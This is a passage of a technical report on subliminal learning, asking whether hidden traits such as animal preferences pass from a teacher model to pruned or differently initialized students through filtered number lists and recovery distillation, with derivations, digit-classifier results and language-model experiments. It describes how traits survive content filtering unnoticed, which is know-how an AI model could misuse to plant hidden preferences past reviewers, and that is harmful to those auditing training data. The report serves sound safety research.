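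Two later NVIDIA projects also started from aligned models. According to Hugging Face's *Nemotron 3 Nano 4B*, NVIDIA pruned the aligned 9-billion-parameter model again, to 42 layers and 3,136 hidden channels, and used the unpruned 9-billion-parameter model as the teacher. The new student is therefore two generations removed from the 12-billion-parameter model. In *Star Elastic* (2026), NVIDIA trained two smaller models nested inside a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model, using 160 billion tokens and a frozen copy of the original as the teacher.

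### Distillation on the student's own text

In all these pipelines, recovery distillation uses text from a fixed collection. *RECAL* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) added a stage of on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text itself. It started with two aligned parent models, Qwen3-8B and the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, and removed about a quarter of each model's parameters by pruning feed-forward neurons. It then fine-tuned each student on answers written by its parent. Next, the student wrote its own answers, and the parent supplied its next-token probabilities at each position in them.

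In ordinary distillation, the student learns how the parent would continue well-written text, while in the on-policy stage it learns how the parent would continue the student's own text, including its mistakes. This can fail if the student starts to repeat itself, because the parent may also assign a high probability to more repetition. The two models' probabilities then match closely even though the answer is useless.

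The loss changes too, from the forward to the reverse KL. The slope for each of the student's logits is no longer q − p but

q · [ln(q / p) − KL(q ‖ p)]

where q is still the student's probability and p the teacher's. In the earlier owl example, the teacher gave "moon", "rain" and "owl" probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Suppose pruning has almost removed "owl" from the student, whose probabilities are now 0.75, 0.249 and 0.001. The slope for "owl" is −0.199 with the forward KL but only −0.0055 with the reverse KL, so the push to restore the word is about 36 times weaker.

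On-policy distillation may therefore do little to restore a preference that pruning has nearly erased, unless earlier training has already brought some of it back. Tang and colleagues also used the reverse KL on text generated by the student, and a preference did transfer, but their student was an unpruned copy of the base model.

#### Choosing neurons with recovery in mind

Jiang and colleagues' method, ReCal, changes which neurons pruning keeps but leaves the recovery training as it was. They first prune a trial copy of the parent in the usual way. They then run the parent's answers through both models and measure the forward KL at each token to see where pruning did the most damage. Finally, they score the unpruned parent's neurons again, giving more weight to the tokens where the two models differed most.

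If d is the damage at a token and c is a neuron's usual score there, the neuron's new score for one answer is

Σ (d / D) · c

where D is the total damage over the answer. The researchers average this score over all the answers. Suppose an answer has four tokens with damage of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.7, so their weights are 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.85. One neuron scores 4 on each of the first three tokens and 0 on the last, and another scores 0 on the first three and 4 on the last. A plain average favours the first neuron, by 3 to 1. ReCal favours the second, by 3.4 to 0.6.

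The unpruned Qwen3-8B solved 61.4% of the problems from three years of AIME, a mathematics competition. Right after pruning, the ReCal student solved 25.7%, and the best ordinary method, Wanda, solved 2.2%. After both stages of recovery, the figures were 48.5% and 41.7%. Part of ReCal's advantage may come from scoring neurons on the parent's full answers, since the ordinary methods used only prompts. On a test of instruction following, however, the ReCal version of a method scored lower than the ordinary version in all eight comparisons.

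ReCal might help a trait survive if the trait affects the parent's probabilities in the answers used for scoring.

Average scores also understate the damage that remains after recovery. When Jiang and colleagues pruned Qwen3-8B with Wanda, the worst-affected fifth of the tokens accounted for about 82% of the damage. The average KL loss on those tokens fell from 2.11 after pruning to 0.71 after fine-tuning and 0.63 after on-policy distillation, which was still almost three times that of the next fifth. If the parent then acquired a new trait and the student trained on its outputs again, these remaining differences would influence the student's updates along with the trait.

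## Theory and digit-classifier experiments when the student has fewer weights

Cloud and colleagues' theorem does not cover a pruned student, which lacks some of the teacher's weights and gives different outputs from the start. Recovery distillation reduces the difference in outputs but cannot restore the missing weights. The closest experiments use small networks that classify handwritten digits. These networks train in minutes, so researchers can change one part at a time.

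### What pruning does to the theorem

When the starting weights differ, the trait enters the student's update only through a small term, proportional to ε, the size of the teacher's step. Cloud and colleagues do not write this term out, but the expansion in their proof supplies it. For softmax cross-entropy, the student's update is

Δθₛ ≈ average of [ Σ (p₀ − q) · g ] + ε · average of [ Σ p₀ · (u − ū) · g ]

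Here q is the student's probability for a token, and p₀ is the teacher's before it acquires the trait. As in the proof for equal weights, u is the rate at which the teacher's logit for the token changes as the teacher's weights move in the direction Δθₜ. The symbol ū is the average of u over the vocabulary, weighted by p₀. The list g contains the slopes of the student's logit with respect to the student's weights. The sums run over the vocabulary and the averages over inputs.

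The mismatch term, which contains p₀ − q, pulls the student toward the unmodified teacher and would be there even if the teacher had no trait. The part with u is the trait term. In an unpruned copy, the mismatch term is zero, and the trait term cannot point away from the teacher's step because its dot product with Δθₜ is a variance.

A pruned student has no counterpart for some of the entries in Δθₜ, so the natural comparison is with the part of Δθₜ that falls on the surviving weights. Let v be the rate at which the student's logit changes as its weights move along that part. The dot product of the trait term with it is

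ε · average of [ Σ p₀·u·v − (Σ p₀·u)(Σ p₀·v) ]

The quantity in square brackets is the covariance of u and v. In an unpruned copy, v equals u, so the covariance is the variance in the original proof. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. It is positive when the student's outputs respond to the inherited part of the teacher's change in roughly the way the teacher's outputs respond to the whole change. Neither pruning nor recovery guarantees this.

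### A student that moves the wrong way

A linear model made up for this report shows how the trait term can reverse. Its output is a weighted sum of two inputs, which each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and have a correlation of 0.8. The parent's weights are (1, 0.5). Pruning deletes the second weight. Recovery distillation then trains the student to match the parent's output under squared error, and the remaining weight rises from 1 to 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4 to make up for the missing input.

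The teacher starts with the parent's weights and is given a trait, a higher output on the input (1, −2). The fastest way to raise that output is a small step e(1, −2), which adds e to the first weight and subtracts 2e from the second. The student then takes one step to imitate the changed teacher on ordinary inputs. With a suitable step size, each of the student's weights changes by the average product of the error and that weight's input. The table compares the pruned student with a full copy of the parent, for this trait and for a second one where the teacher's step is e(1, 0.5).

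| | Teacher's step e(1, −2) | Teacher's step e(1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the full copy's weights | (−0.6e, −1.2e) | (+1.4e, +1.3e) |
| Dot product with the teacher's direction | +1.8e | +2.05e |
| Change in the pruned student's weight | −0.6e | +1.4e |

For the step e(1, −2), the teacher's first weight rises, but the pruned student's only weight falls by 0.6e, which lowers its output on (1, −2) by 0.6e. The full copy's first weight also falls by 0.6e, but its second weight falls by 1.2e, which adds 2.4e to the output, so its output on (1, −2) rises by 1.8e overall.

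The reversal happens because the trait concerns an unusual input. On ordinary data the two inputs have similar values, so subtracting 2e from the second weight outweighs adding e to the first, and the change in the teacher's output usually has the opposite sign to the first input. A student that can see only the first input therefore learns to lower its weight. The pruned student does pick up the trait that raises the output on (1, 0.5), an input typical of the data. The reversal also depends on the correlation between the inputs. If it were r instead of 0.8, the student's weight would change by (1 − 2r)e for the first trait, so it would move the wrong way only when r is above 0.5.

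The example shows that a reversal is possible, not that it is common. If pruning had deleted the first weight instead of the second, the dot product would have been +2.4e, which adds to the other student's −0.6e to give the full copy's 1.8e. In any linear model, the full copy's dot product is the sum of each weight's contribution, and this total cannot be negative even though single contributions can. A student that keeps a random half of the weights therefore keeps half the total on average. With many surviving weights, a reversal should be unlikely unless large contributions of opposite sign nearly cancel. However, real pruning does not choose weights at random, and in a nonlinear network it also changes what the surviving weights do.

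### What recovery does to the mismatch

Right after pruning, when the surviving weight is still 1, the mismatch pushes it up by 0.4 in a single step. If e is 0.01, the trait pushes it down by only 0.006. Once the weight reaches 1.4, the mismatch term is zero and only the trait term remains. The student still does not match the parent exactly, since its mean squared error has fallen from 0.25 to 0.09 and can fall no further. So a loss that levels off above zero, as Bielik-Minitron-7B's did, does not by itself mean that the mismatch will outweigh the trait, because that depends on whether the student is still improving.

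That applies only to the data the student recovered on. If it next trains on inputs with a correlation of 0, the best value for its weight becomes 1, so the mismatch pushes the weight down by 0.4 while the trait pushes it up by 0.01. A language model that recovers on web text and then trains on number lists may be in a similar position. Researchers can allow for this by training a second student on the outputs of the unmodified teacher. At the first step, the mismatch pushes both students equally, so any difference between them comes from the trait.

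### Why the positions of weights cannot matter in themselves

Shuffling a student's hidden neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves its outputs unchanged. Gradient descent also updates each neuron as it would have without the shuffle, so the student picks up just as much of the trait from the same data. But the theorem's dot product compares weights position by position, so the shuffle could make it near zero or negative.

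Matching weights therefore help only because they make two networks compute similar outputs and respond similarly to training. Two networks can be similar in both ways without having the same weights in the same positions, so the share of a matrix kept after pruning, such as the 48% in the width-pruned Llama student, indicates either similarity only indirectly.

### Smaller students in the digit experiments

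Cloud and colleagues tested smaller students using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their network has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, two hidden layers of 256 units, and ten outputs for the digits. They added 50 auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. They made the teacher by training this network for five epochs on the ten digit outputs alone. The student started as a copy of the untrained network, and they trained it for five epochs to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. They used no digit images to train the student and did not train its digit outputs.

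The student still identified digits correctly far more often than the 10% expected by chance, and with more auxiliary outputs its accuracy came close to the teacher's. The trait here is the ability to recognize digits, which the student learned from inputs and outputs unrelated to digits.

Cloud and colleagues then tried students with half the teacher's width or one layer fewer, along with larger students and some with different activation functions. The smaller students started with their own random weights rather than weights pruned from the teacher. They did not learn to recognize digits when trained directly on the teacher's auxiliary outputs.

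The result changed when the researchers added a stage called behavioural matching. The student first learned to imitate the auxiliary outputs of the network from which the teacher started, then trained on the finished teacher's outputs. Students of all the tested designs recovered part of the effect, and the design made little difference. A network half as wide as the teacher could therefore learn subliminally without inheriting any weights.

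In a test with only three auxiliary outputs, more behavioural matching raised accuracy until it levelled off at around 37%, or lower when the matching used digit images instead of noise. Cloud and colleagues think the small number of outputs caused this plateau, because even a student that shared the teacher's starting weights showed limited transfer with three outputs.

If the teacher acquires its trait after recovery distillation, the distillation is a form of behavioural matching, because the student first learns to imitate the model from which the teacher will start. Matching shrinks the mismatch term in the formula for the student's update. It does not obviously make the trait term point the right way, but the digit results suggest that the trait term helped on balance even between networks with unrelated weights. A pruned student also benefits from copied weights.

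### The kernel account

Li and colleagues explain transfer in such classifiers with what they call a chained cross-task kernel, a formula that links training on the auxiliary outputs to changes in the digit outputs. Let x be an image of a digit and n a noise input. The Jacobian J(x) is a table of slopes showing how each unit in the last hidden layer would change on input x if each weight below it increased slightly. The kernel K compares the two inputs:

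K(x, n) = J(x) · J(n)ᵀ

Its entries tend to be large when the same weights strongly affect the hidden layer on both inputs. Two matrices, or heads, read that layer. The digit head W_d produces the scores for the ten digits, and the auxiliary head W_a produces the auxiliary outputs. Putting the heads and the kernel together gives

M = W_d · K(x, n) · W_aᵀ

which measures how far training on an auxiliary output for the noise carries over to each digit score for the image.

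Now suppose the teacher takes one training step on the image and the student takes one step to match it on the noise. Li and colleagues work this out for networks with the same starting weights. Written so that the two networks may differ, and leaving out the mismatch term, the change in the student's digit scores is approximately

c · Mₛ · Mₜᵀ · d

where d is the change in scores that would lower the teacher's loss fastest, and c is a positive number. The matrix Mₜᵀ turns the teacher's training on the image into a change in its auxiliary outputs on the noise, and Mₛ turns the student's imitation of that change into new digit scores.

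Because both networks start from θ₀, Li and colleagues set the student's Jacobian equal to the teacher's, which makes Mₛ and Mₜ the same matrix, M. The product Mₛ · Mₜᵀ then becomes M · Mᵀ, which cannot reverse a direction d, since the dot product of d with M · Mᵀ · d is the squared length of Mᵀ · d and so is never negative. The student's scores therefore move toward the right answer or, at worst, at right angles to it. This is not guaranteed if the Jacobians differ.

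Pruning makes the Jacobians different, but the argument does not strictly require them to be equal. Each entry of M is a sum with one term for every weight below the heads. If the surviving weights are a representative sample, a pruned student's M could be close to a scaled-down version of its teacher's, and the guarantee would nearly hold. M has one row for each digit and one column for each auxiliary output, however many hidden units the network has, so researchers could calculate it for a pruned student and its parent and compare the two directly. Nobody appears to have done so.

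#### Tests of the account

Li and colleagues tested a classifier with one hidden layer of 100 units and 20 auxiliary outputs. A student with the teacher's starting weights reached 75.2% accuracy. It reached 73.1% when they trained only the weights below the heads, and 8.4%, the same as with no training, when they trained only the auxiliary head. The transfer therefore passes through the hidden layer, as the formula implies.

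The kernel also depends on the inputs. Random noise affects the hidden layer in many different ways, so it is likely to involve some of the weights that matter for digits. Li and colleagues found that noise worked better than real digit images, then tested the same idea in Qwen2.5-7B with a teacher prompted to love cats. The student named cats in 90.8% of its answers after training on number lists, 63.1% after training on responses to random words, and 34.3% after training on answers to medical questions, compared with about 3% before training. They filtered the two text datasets only for the word "cat", so some of the transfer through text may have been overt. If ordinary text transmits traits less strongly, recovery distillation may transfer less of a hidden trait per token than the number lists did in the original experiments.

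In another test on Qwen, researchers trained the student to match the prompted teacher's last hidden layer on a random selection of its 3,584 channels. With 500 channels, about 14%, the student named cats about 88% of the time, close to the teacher's 90.1%. This suggests that the signal is spread widely enough to survive the loss of many channels, although the test did not involve pruning because the student kept all its own channels.

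### Whether the hidden layers have to match

Li and colleagues call shared initialization "a strict prerequisite" for subliminal learning, citing a student that scored 9.5% when its teacher had started from different weights. Cloud and colleagues also found no transfer in this case without behavioural matching.

Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, show that the claim is too strong. They used nearly the same classifier as Cloud and colleagues but changed the student's starting weights one part at a time. When they gave the student new random weights in one or both of its hidden layers, transfer weakened but returned with enough auxiliary outputs. New random weights in the auxiliary head severely reduced transfer, and new ones in the digit head eliminated it. The two networks mainly needed to share their output heads.

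In the most favourable set-up, the student's hidden layers started with random weights unrelated to the teacher's. Brockers and colleagues gave the student 500 auxiliary outputs and 5 million noise inputs, and froze the teacher's digit head and the student's auxiliary head to keep the two networks' heads identical. The student matched the teacher's 96.8% accuracy.

The teacher's last hidden layer has 256 units, and the 500 auxiliary outputs are different weighted sums of their values, which are enough to work out all 256. A student that matches every auxiliary output must therefore reproduce that layer, and the shared digit head can then use it to classify digits. Ten auxiliary outputs capture only about 10/256, or 4%, of the variation in the layer, so a student trained on them learns much less. What the student learns on noise must also transfer to real digits. This failed when the student's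 first hidden layer was much too narrow to imitate the teacher, or so wide that it overfitted the noise. Students with one layer more or fewer than the teacher still learned, and so did a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters.

A new random seed changes the heads as well as the hidden layers, which mostly resolves the contradiction with the other experiments. Brockers and colleagues prove that a new digit head is enough to prevent transfer on average. The student's digit head receives no training, and a random head is equally likely to have its ten rows in any order. Even if the hidden layers separate the digits perfectly, the head assigns the ten labels at random, so the average accuracy over many students is 10%. The failures reported by Li and colleagues and by Cloud and colleagues would therefore be expected even if the hidden layers did not need to match.

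The same proof makes the behavioural matching result hard to explain. Cloud and colleagues write that the student matched the starting network's auxiliary outputs. If the student's digit head was random and untrained, its accuracy should have averaged 10% however well the matching worked, but it levelled off at 37%. Perhaps the matching also covered the digit outputs, or the two digit heads were related in a way the paper does not describe. Recovery distillation avoids this problem because the student language model normally learns to match its teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

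Brockers and colleagues do not conclude that starting weights are irrelevant. According to their theory, some transfer is possible if the digit heads are compatible and the networks share either their hidden layers or their auxiliary heads, but good transfer requires all of these. They also derive what happens if the student's auxiliary head is a noisy copy of the teacher's. Let r be the typical length of the noise added to a row of the head, divided by the length of the row itself. The average alignment between the two networks' updates then falls to at most

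1 / √(1 + r²)

of its original value. Noise half as large as the weights leaves up to 89% of the alignment. With enough noise, the dot product in the theorem can become zero or negative, as it did in the linear example. If the hidden layers started out the same, however, training moves the damaged head back toward the teacher's.

### How far the networks can drift apart

The experiments described so far mostly replace a part of the network completely or leave it intact. A pruned student is in between, so it matters whether transfer fades gradually or stops suddenly as two networks become less similar. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) tested this in a classifier with two hidden layers of 512 units and three auxiliary outputs. The experiment added increasing amounts of random noise to the teacher's starting weights, in 16 steps from an exact copy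 of the student's to nearly independent weights. The student's accuracy fell smoothly, with no single point at which transfer stopped.

They also measured how similarly the two networks represent the same images, using centered kernel alignment (CKA). A score of 1 means that the hidden layers arrange the images in the same way, even if the neurons are in a different order. Across the 16 steps, CKA and the student's accuracy had a correlation of 0.98. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because adding noise lowers both, and any two quantities that fall together will be highly correlated. Half the effect remained at a CKA of about 0.85 in this experiment, but in another of their experiments the student's accuracy had dropped to chance when CKA was still 0.89, so a high score does not guarantee transfer.

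That other experiment varied how far the teacher moved from the shared starting weights by changing its learning rate:

| Teacher's learning rate | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 91.9% | 56.8% |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 49.9% |
| 0.003 | 96.6% | 27.5% |
| 0.01 | 94.8% | 10.4% |

Transfer was strong at the lowest of these rates, even though the teacher's first weight matrix had changed by 41% of its original size. At the highest rate, the student learned nothing from the teacher, although the teacher still recognized digits well. A teacher can evidently change a good deal before it becomes too different from the student for transfer to work. This suggests that a lightly fine-tuned version of the parent would pass hidden traits to a pruned language model more easily than a heavily retrained one would.

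Chauhan and Shah also trained the student on the average of several teachers, only one of which shared the student's starting weights. The student's accuracy fell from 64.3% with that teacher alone to 34.8% with two teachers and 19.8% with five. If Meta averaged the probabilities of its two teachers for Llama 3.2, the 70B model may have weakened any subliminal signal from the parent in the same way.

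These accuracies are comparable only within each experiment. The same basic set-up gave 42.3%, 54.3% and 64.3% with different sets of random seeds.

In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) found a way to predict transfer before training the student. Madl calculated the cosine of the angle between the student's first update and the teacher's total change in the layers below the heads. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Ranking 54 kinds of noise input by this cosine gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the student's final accuracy (rank correlation 0.95). Madl's accuracy predictions for five new kinds of noise were off by about 6 percentage points on average.

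The cosines were tiny. In one of the five new cases, a cosine of 0.056, an angle of about 87 degrees, led to an accuracy of 82.5%. Movement almost at right angles to the teacher's direction can therefore be enough to raise the student's accuracy if it continues over many steps, which helps answer the objection that the theorem permits such movement. When the teacher started from a different random seed, the overlap was zero or negative, and the student's accuracy stayed at chance.

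One could calculate the same cosine for a student pruned from its teacher, using only the surviving weights. In the linear example, it would be positive for the trait that transferred and negative for the one that did not. But Madl found that the method was unreliable in language models, so a low cosine in a language model would not show that the student is safe from hidden traits.

### From separate heads to one vocabulary

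A language model has a single output matrix with one row for each token, instead of separate digit and auxiliary heads. Brockers and colleagues expect their result to extend to this case. If a teacher with a preference for owls generates number lists, the rows for numbers would act as the auxiliary head and the row for "owl" as the digit head.

If this is correct, many pruned students should be able to pick up hidden traits, because they inherit both kinds of row from the parent. The depth-pruned Llama student and Bielik-Minitron-7B keep all the parent's hidden channels, so pruning need not change their output matrices. Students that lose hidden channels also lose columns of the output matrix. Brockers and colleagues did not test the effect of losing these columns, because they varied the width of the first hidden layer but kept the last one the same size as the teacher's. The Llama 3.2 students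 may have inherited less of the parent's output matrix, because they use one matrix for both input and output.

The limits measured in digit classifiers will not carry over exactly to language models. Brockers and colleagues found that transfer collapsed when the last hidden layer had thousands of units, even with identical starting weights, mainly because the student's auxiliary head drifted during training. But Li and colleagues found strong transfer in Qwen2.5-7B, whose hidden layers also have thousands of units.

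The language-model pairings in which transfer failed do not show whether the hidden layers or the output matrix matters more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano reportedly started from different weights, so they would differ in both. Testing which matters more would require language models that share one but not the other.

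## Transfer between language models of different sizes and starting weights

In digit classifiers, a hidden trait can pass between networks that share only some of their starting weights. Tang and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models by varying how closely the teacher and student were related. Their results show how much transfer remains as two models have less in common, although they did not prune any models.

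### How the pairs differ

Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M and variants of it from the PolyPythia collection. Some variants start from the same random weights as the original but see the training text in a different order, while others differ in both starting weights and text order. The collection also has models that are supposed to differ only in their starting weights, but Tang and colleagues found that these had been reset to the original's weights just after training began, so they trained their own. They also used OLMo models pretrained on three different text datasets.

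For hard-label distillation, the researchers fine-tuned each teacher on 50 sentences such as "My favorite animal is the", completed with the chosen animal. The rest followed the owl experiment, with each student training on 10,000 of its teacher's filtered number lists. These base models continue text instead of answering questions, so they measured the probability a model gave the animal's name at the end of 50 new sentences.

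Each student had a matched control, which was trained with the same settings on numbers from the teacher's base model. The controls were needed because training on any numbers can change a model's preferences. In one Pythia variant, training on neutral numbers lowered the probability of "dog" from 0.82% to a median of 0.43%.

The researchers tried many training settings and counted "exceedances", which are students that give the animal a higher probability than every control for the same animal and the same pair of models. For example, if the highest control gives "dog" a probability of 2%, a student that gives it 2.5% is an exceedance. If that student's own matched control gives "dog" 1%, the student's gain is 1.5 percentage points.

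Some students will beat every control by luck. To estimate how many, the researchers shuffled the student and control labels across runs 20,000 times, recounting each time. For Pythia models that shared neither starting weights nor data order, the actual exceedance rate was 19%, while 95% of the shuffles gave a rate of 2.2% or less.

### Results with number lists

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
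|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo 1B** | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 |
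| **Different sizes or designs** | | |
| Pythia-160M with Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia-160M with OLMo 1B | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row, far more runs beat all the controls than chance would produce, so subliminal learning does not require a shared initialization. But most of the effect disappears when the models differ. The medians include only runs that beat all the controls, so they overstate the typical result in the weaker rows. When two Pythia models shared neither starting weights nor data order, about four in five runs failed to beat all the controls, and half of those that succeeded gained less than a percentage point. A few gained much more, including one student that gained 61 points.

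In Pythia, sharing starting weights clearly helped transfer. Averaged over all runs for the dog preference, including the failures, pairs with the same starting weights gained 6.8 points more than pairs that differed in both starting weights and data order. Sharing only the data order made no significant difference.

Among the OLMo models, shared starting weights gave no clear advantage. The same-model pairs did best, but the three kinds of mismatched pair did not differ significantly from one another. One possible reason is that the OLMo models with the same starting weights were pretrained on different text, which may separate two models more than training on the same text in a different order. The OLMo models also began with a higher probability for the tested animal, elephant (2.3% to 3.5%), so a gain of two percentage points is a smaller relative increase for them than for most of the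 Pythia models.

Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M have different numbers of layers and hidden channels, so they cannot have started from the same weights. Preferences still passed between them in both directions. The direction relevant to pruning is from the larger model to the smaller. In that direction, 31% of runs beat every control when the two models had seen their training text in the same order, with a median gain of 3.6 points. When the order differed, 11% of runs did.

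### When two models last had the same weights

In the Pythia comparisons, models with a shared initialization started pretraining from the same random weights, then trained separately on about 300 billion tokens. In the owl experiment, the student began as a copy of a finished model. A pruned student also gets its weights from a finished model, so the rows for different Pythia models may underestimate how easily such a student could pick up a trait.

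Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M with the original starting weights, data order and training software version, but on 8 graphics processors instead of 32. Changing the number of processors can cause small numerical differences that build up over a long training run. Transfer between the retrained model and the original was only about as strong as between models trained with different data orders. Identical starting weights therefore do not ensure strong transfer by the end of pretraining.

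Transfer held up much better between different stages of one training run. The researchers built number lists from the frequencies used by a dog-loving teacher made from Pythia-160M at 115,000 steps. Students taken from the same run at 100,000 steps or later, up to the final step at 143,000, all picked up the preference strongly. The last of these students had trained for 28,000 steps more than its teacher's base model. Each step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the difference is

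28,000 × 1,024 × 2,048 ≈ 59 billion tokens.

NVIDIA's pruned Llama students trained on 94 billion tokens during recovery, not much more than Pythia's further training. However, Pythia's learning rate had already fallen to its minimum by 115,000 steps, so its weights may have moved less than a pruned student's do. The Pythia students also had no weights removed. The result suggests that transfer can still happen after tens of billions of tokens of further training, but it cannot show how pruning affects transfer.

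A model's ability to pass on a trait develops separately from its ability to pick one up during pretraining. For example, Pythia-160M at 85,000 steps was a better teacher than student. A pruned model that fails to learn a trait from its parent might therefore have become a poor student in general, even if its remaining weights still closely match the parent's.

### Transfer through the teacher's probabilities

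The soft-label experiments more closely resemble recovery distillation, which trains the student on logits. In these experiments, the student wrote continuations of ordinary documents and the teacher scored them. The control students learned from a placebo teacher that Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned on documents without animals.

After a filter removed text about the animal, a larger model checked a sample of the rest and found references to the animal in only 0.29% of the students' texts, compared with 0.09% of the controls'.

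For two of the animals, bear and lion, ten versions of Pythia-160M served as teachers and students in every combination. Every student gave the animal a higher probability than its control did. Students did not consistently learn more from a teacher made from their own base model than from other teachers, which differs sharply from the results with numbers.

The preference for bears also passed between models of different sizes and families in 26 of 30 pairs. The models included Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, an OLMo model made by AMD, and small models from two generations of Qwen. In all four pairs where the preference did not pass, the teacher had at least a billion parameters and the student was Pythia-160M. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student picked up more of the preference from a teacher made from a different base model than from one made from its own. In five of those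 13, the teacher made from the different base had the weaker preference.

A teacher from the student's own base model had no advantage, though it should have had one if the transfer depended mainly on matching weights. This suggests that most of the transfer happened openly, through the raised probability for "bear" itself.

### Removing the animal words

In one test, Tang and colleagues removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss by deleting their logits from both models before applying the softmax, so the student received no direct training signal to raise or lower those logits.

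Between identical models, some transfer survived. From Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, almost none did.

Some of the tokens left in the loss may still have been related to bears, but this contrast makes it less likely that they fully explain the same-model result. Pythia-410M uses the same tokens as Pythia-160M, so it should have been able to learn from them too. When the animal names were included, the 160M teacher influenced Pythia-410M more than it influenced a copy of itself. The transfer that survived between identical models therefore probably depended at least partly on their matching weights, which would make it subliminal. The researchers do not draw this inference, which rests on one preference in two small models.

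The results suggest that recovery distillation can pass on a preference to a pruned student regardless of which weights the student inherited. Recovery distillation's use of fixed text and the forward KL should not prevent this. When Tang and colleagues replaced the student's own writing with real documents, or the reverse KL with the forward KL, every student still came to prefer bears more than its control did. The transfer also doesn't require many different texts. With the same number of training steps, a few hundred gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did.

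If a pruned student shares its teacher's preference after ordinary recovery, the preference may have come entirely from the probabilities of words openly related to it, so the match does not show that the inherited weights helped.

### Limits of these experiments

All of the models were base models, most very small, and the traits were preferences for animals, trees and colours. In the number experiments on Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability. In one set of tests on identical models, students that had picked up the trait had an average loss per token about 1 to 4 higher after 20 passes through the data than before, which multiplies perplexity by about 3 to 55. A developer would not release a model with that much damage. However, weaker transfer was detectable much earlier in training, and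 the OLMo models were hardly damaged.

The students in the main experiments also trained with LoRA, unlike those in recovery distillation. When Tang and colleagues trained all of Pythia-160M's weights on number lists with AdamW, a widely used optimizer, they found no transfer at any of eight learning rates, even from an identical teacher. They cite an online post by Lawrence Feng, who also found no transfer with 10,000 examples but did with far more data. Recovery distillation uses far more data than that, so the negative result may not apply to it.

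### Failures between model families

Other researchers have looked for transfer between larger models and found none. Blank and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on number lists from OLMo 3 7B and the other way round. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the teacher's favourite animal before and after training:

| Teacher → student | Cat | Dog | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo → Qwen | 2.0 → 1.2 | 10.1 → 5.2 | 8.4 → 2.6 |
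| Qwen → OLMo | 1.5 → 1.7 | 11.9 → 13.2 | 11.3 → 6.2 |

They also trained four other sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on numbers generated by a 7B teacher with a preference for cats. Their rate of "cat" answers changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. In a copy of the 7B model, the rate rose from 2% to about 68%.

These comparisons use the untrained student as the baseline, not a control trained on neutral numbers. Several of the rates fell, probably because of the number training, and a general fall could hide a small increase from transfer. The results rule out an effect close to the size of that between identical models, but not a gain of about one percentage point.

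*Beyond Owls* tested letter counting with a proper control. The teacher was a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters, fine-tuned to count how often a letter appears in a list of words. Students trained on 11,000 of its answers to unrelated instructions, with anything about letters or spelling filtered out. A student from the same base model improved from 27.3% to 44.1% correct, and to 59.8% when the researchers restricted LoRA to the attention layers of both teacher and student.

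They then used the Qwen teacher's answers to train Nemotron 3 Nano, an NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters. It scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control trained on answers from an ordinary Qwen model. Direct training raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it could learn the task. The test had 3,300 questions, so even a gain of two percentage points would have been hard to miss. *Beyond Owls* notes that this result agrees with Cloud and colleagues' earlier failed attempts at transfer.

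These failures are consistent with the small effects in Pythia and OLMo. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of student models and looked for any that did unusually well, while the other teams tested a few models with settings that work for identical models. Those teams could easily have missed a gain of one or two points in a minority of runs.

More data can also reveal a weak effect. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B students trained on a million number lists, 100 times the usual amount, from a Qwen teacher prompted to love cats. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but smaller runs showed the same gap.

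Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, even between identical copies, but Blank and colleagues found it between copies of Llama 3.1 8B for some animal preferences. Llama 3.1 8B, the parent of several well-known pruned models, can therefore pick up hidden preferences, though not every preference and not in every set-up.

### The steering-vector account

Blank and colleagues offer an explanation for why a trait passes easily between identical models but rarely between different ones. They calculate the steering vector that mimics a system prompt such as "You love cats" as

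v = average of [ h(trait prompt) − h(neutral prompt) ]

where h is the list of values in the hidden channels and the average runs over many number prompts.

Adding the vector makes the model talk about cats and slightly changes its other outputs, including the numbers it picks. The filter removes anything about cats, but the changes to the numbers remain. A student that starts from the same model can predict those numbers better by learning to add a similar vector, which then makes it prefer cats.

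Suppose the vector for cats in one model also makes the number 7 more likely. A copy of that model trained on lists with extra 7s may learn the vector and start to prefer cats. In a second model, the vector for cats might make 3 more likely. If that model trains on the same lists, whatever it learns to produce more 7s will probably be unrelated to cats.

Several measurements support this account. During training, the student's hidden channels shifted in a direction increasingly similar to the teacher's vector. Undoing the shift along that direction removed more than half of the student's preference. Adding the vector to an untrained Qwen model at a single position in the prompt also helped it predict the cat-loving teacher's numbers. The average loss on those numbers fell from 0.727 to 0.682, about a third of the improvement from giving the model the cat prompt.

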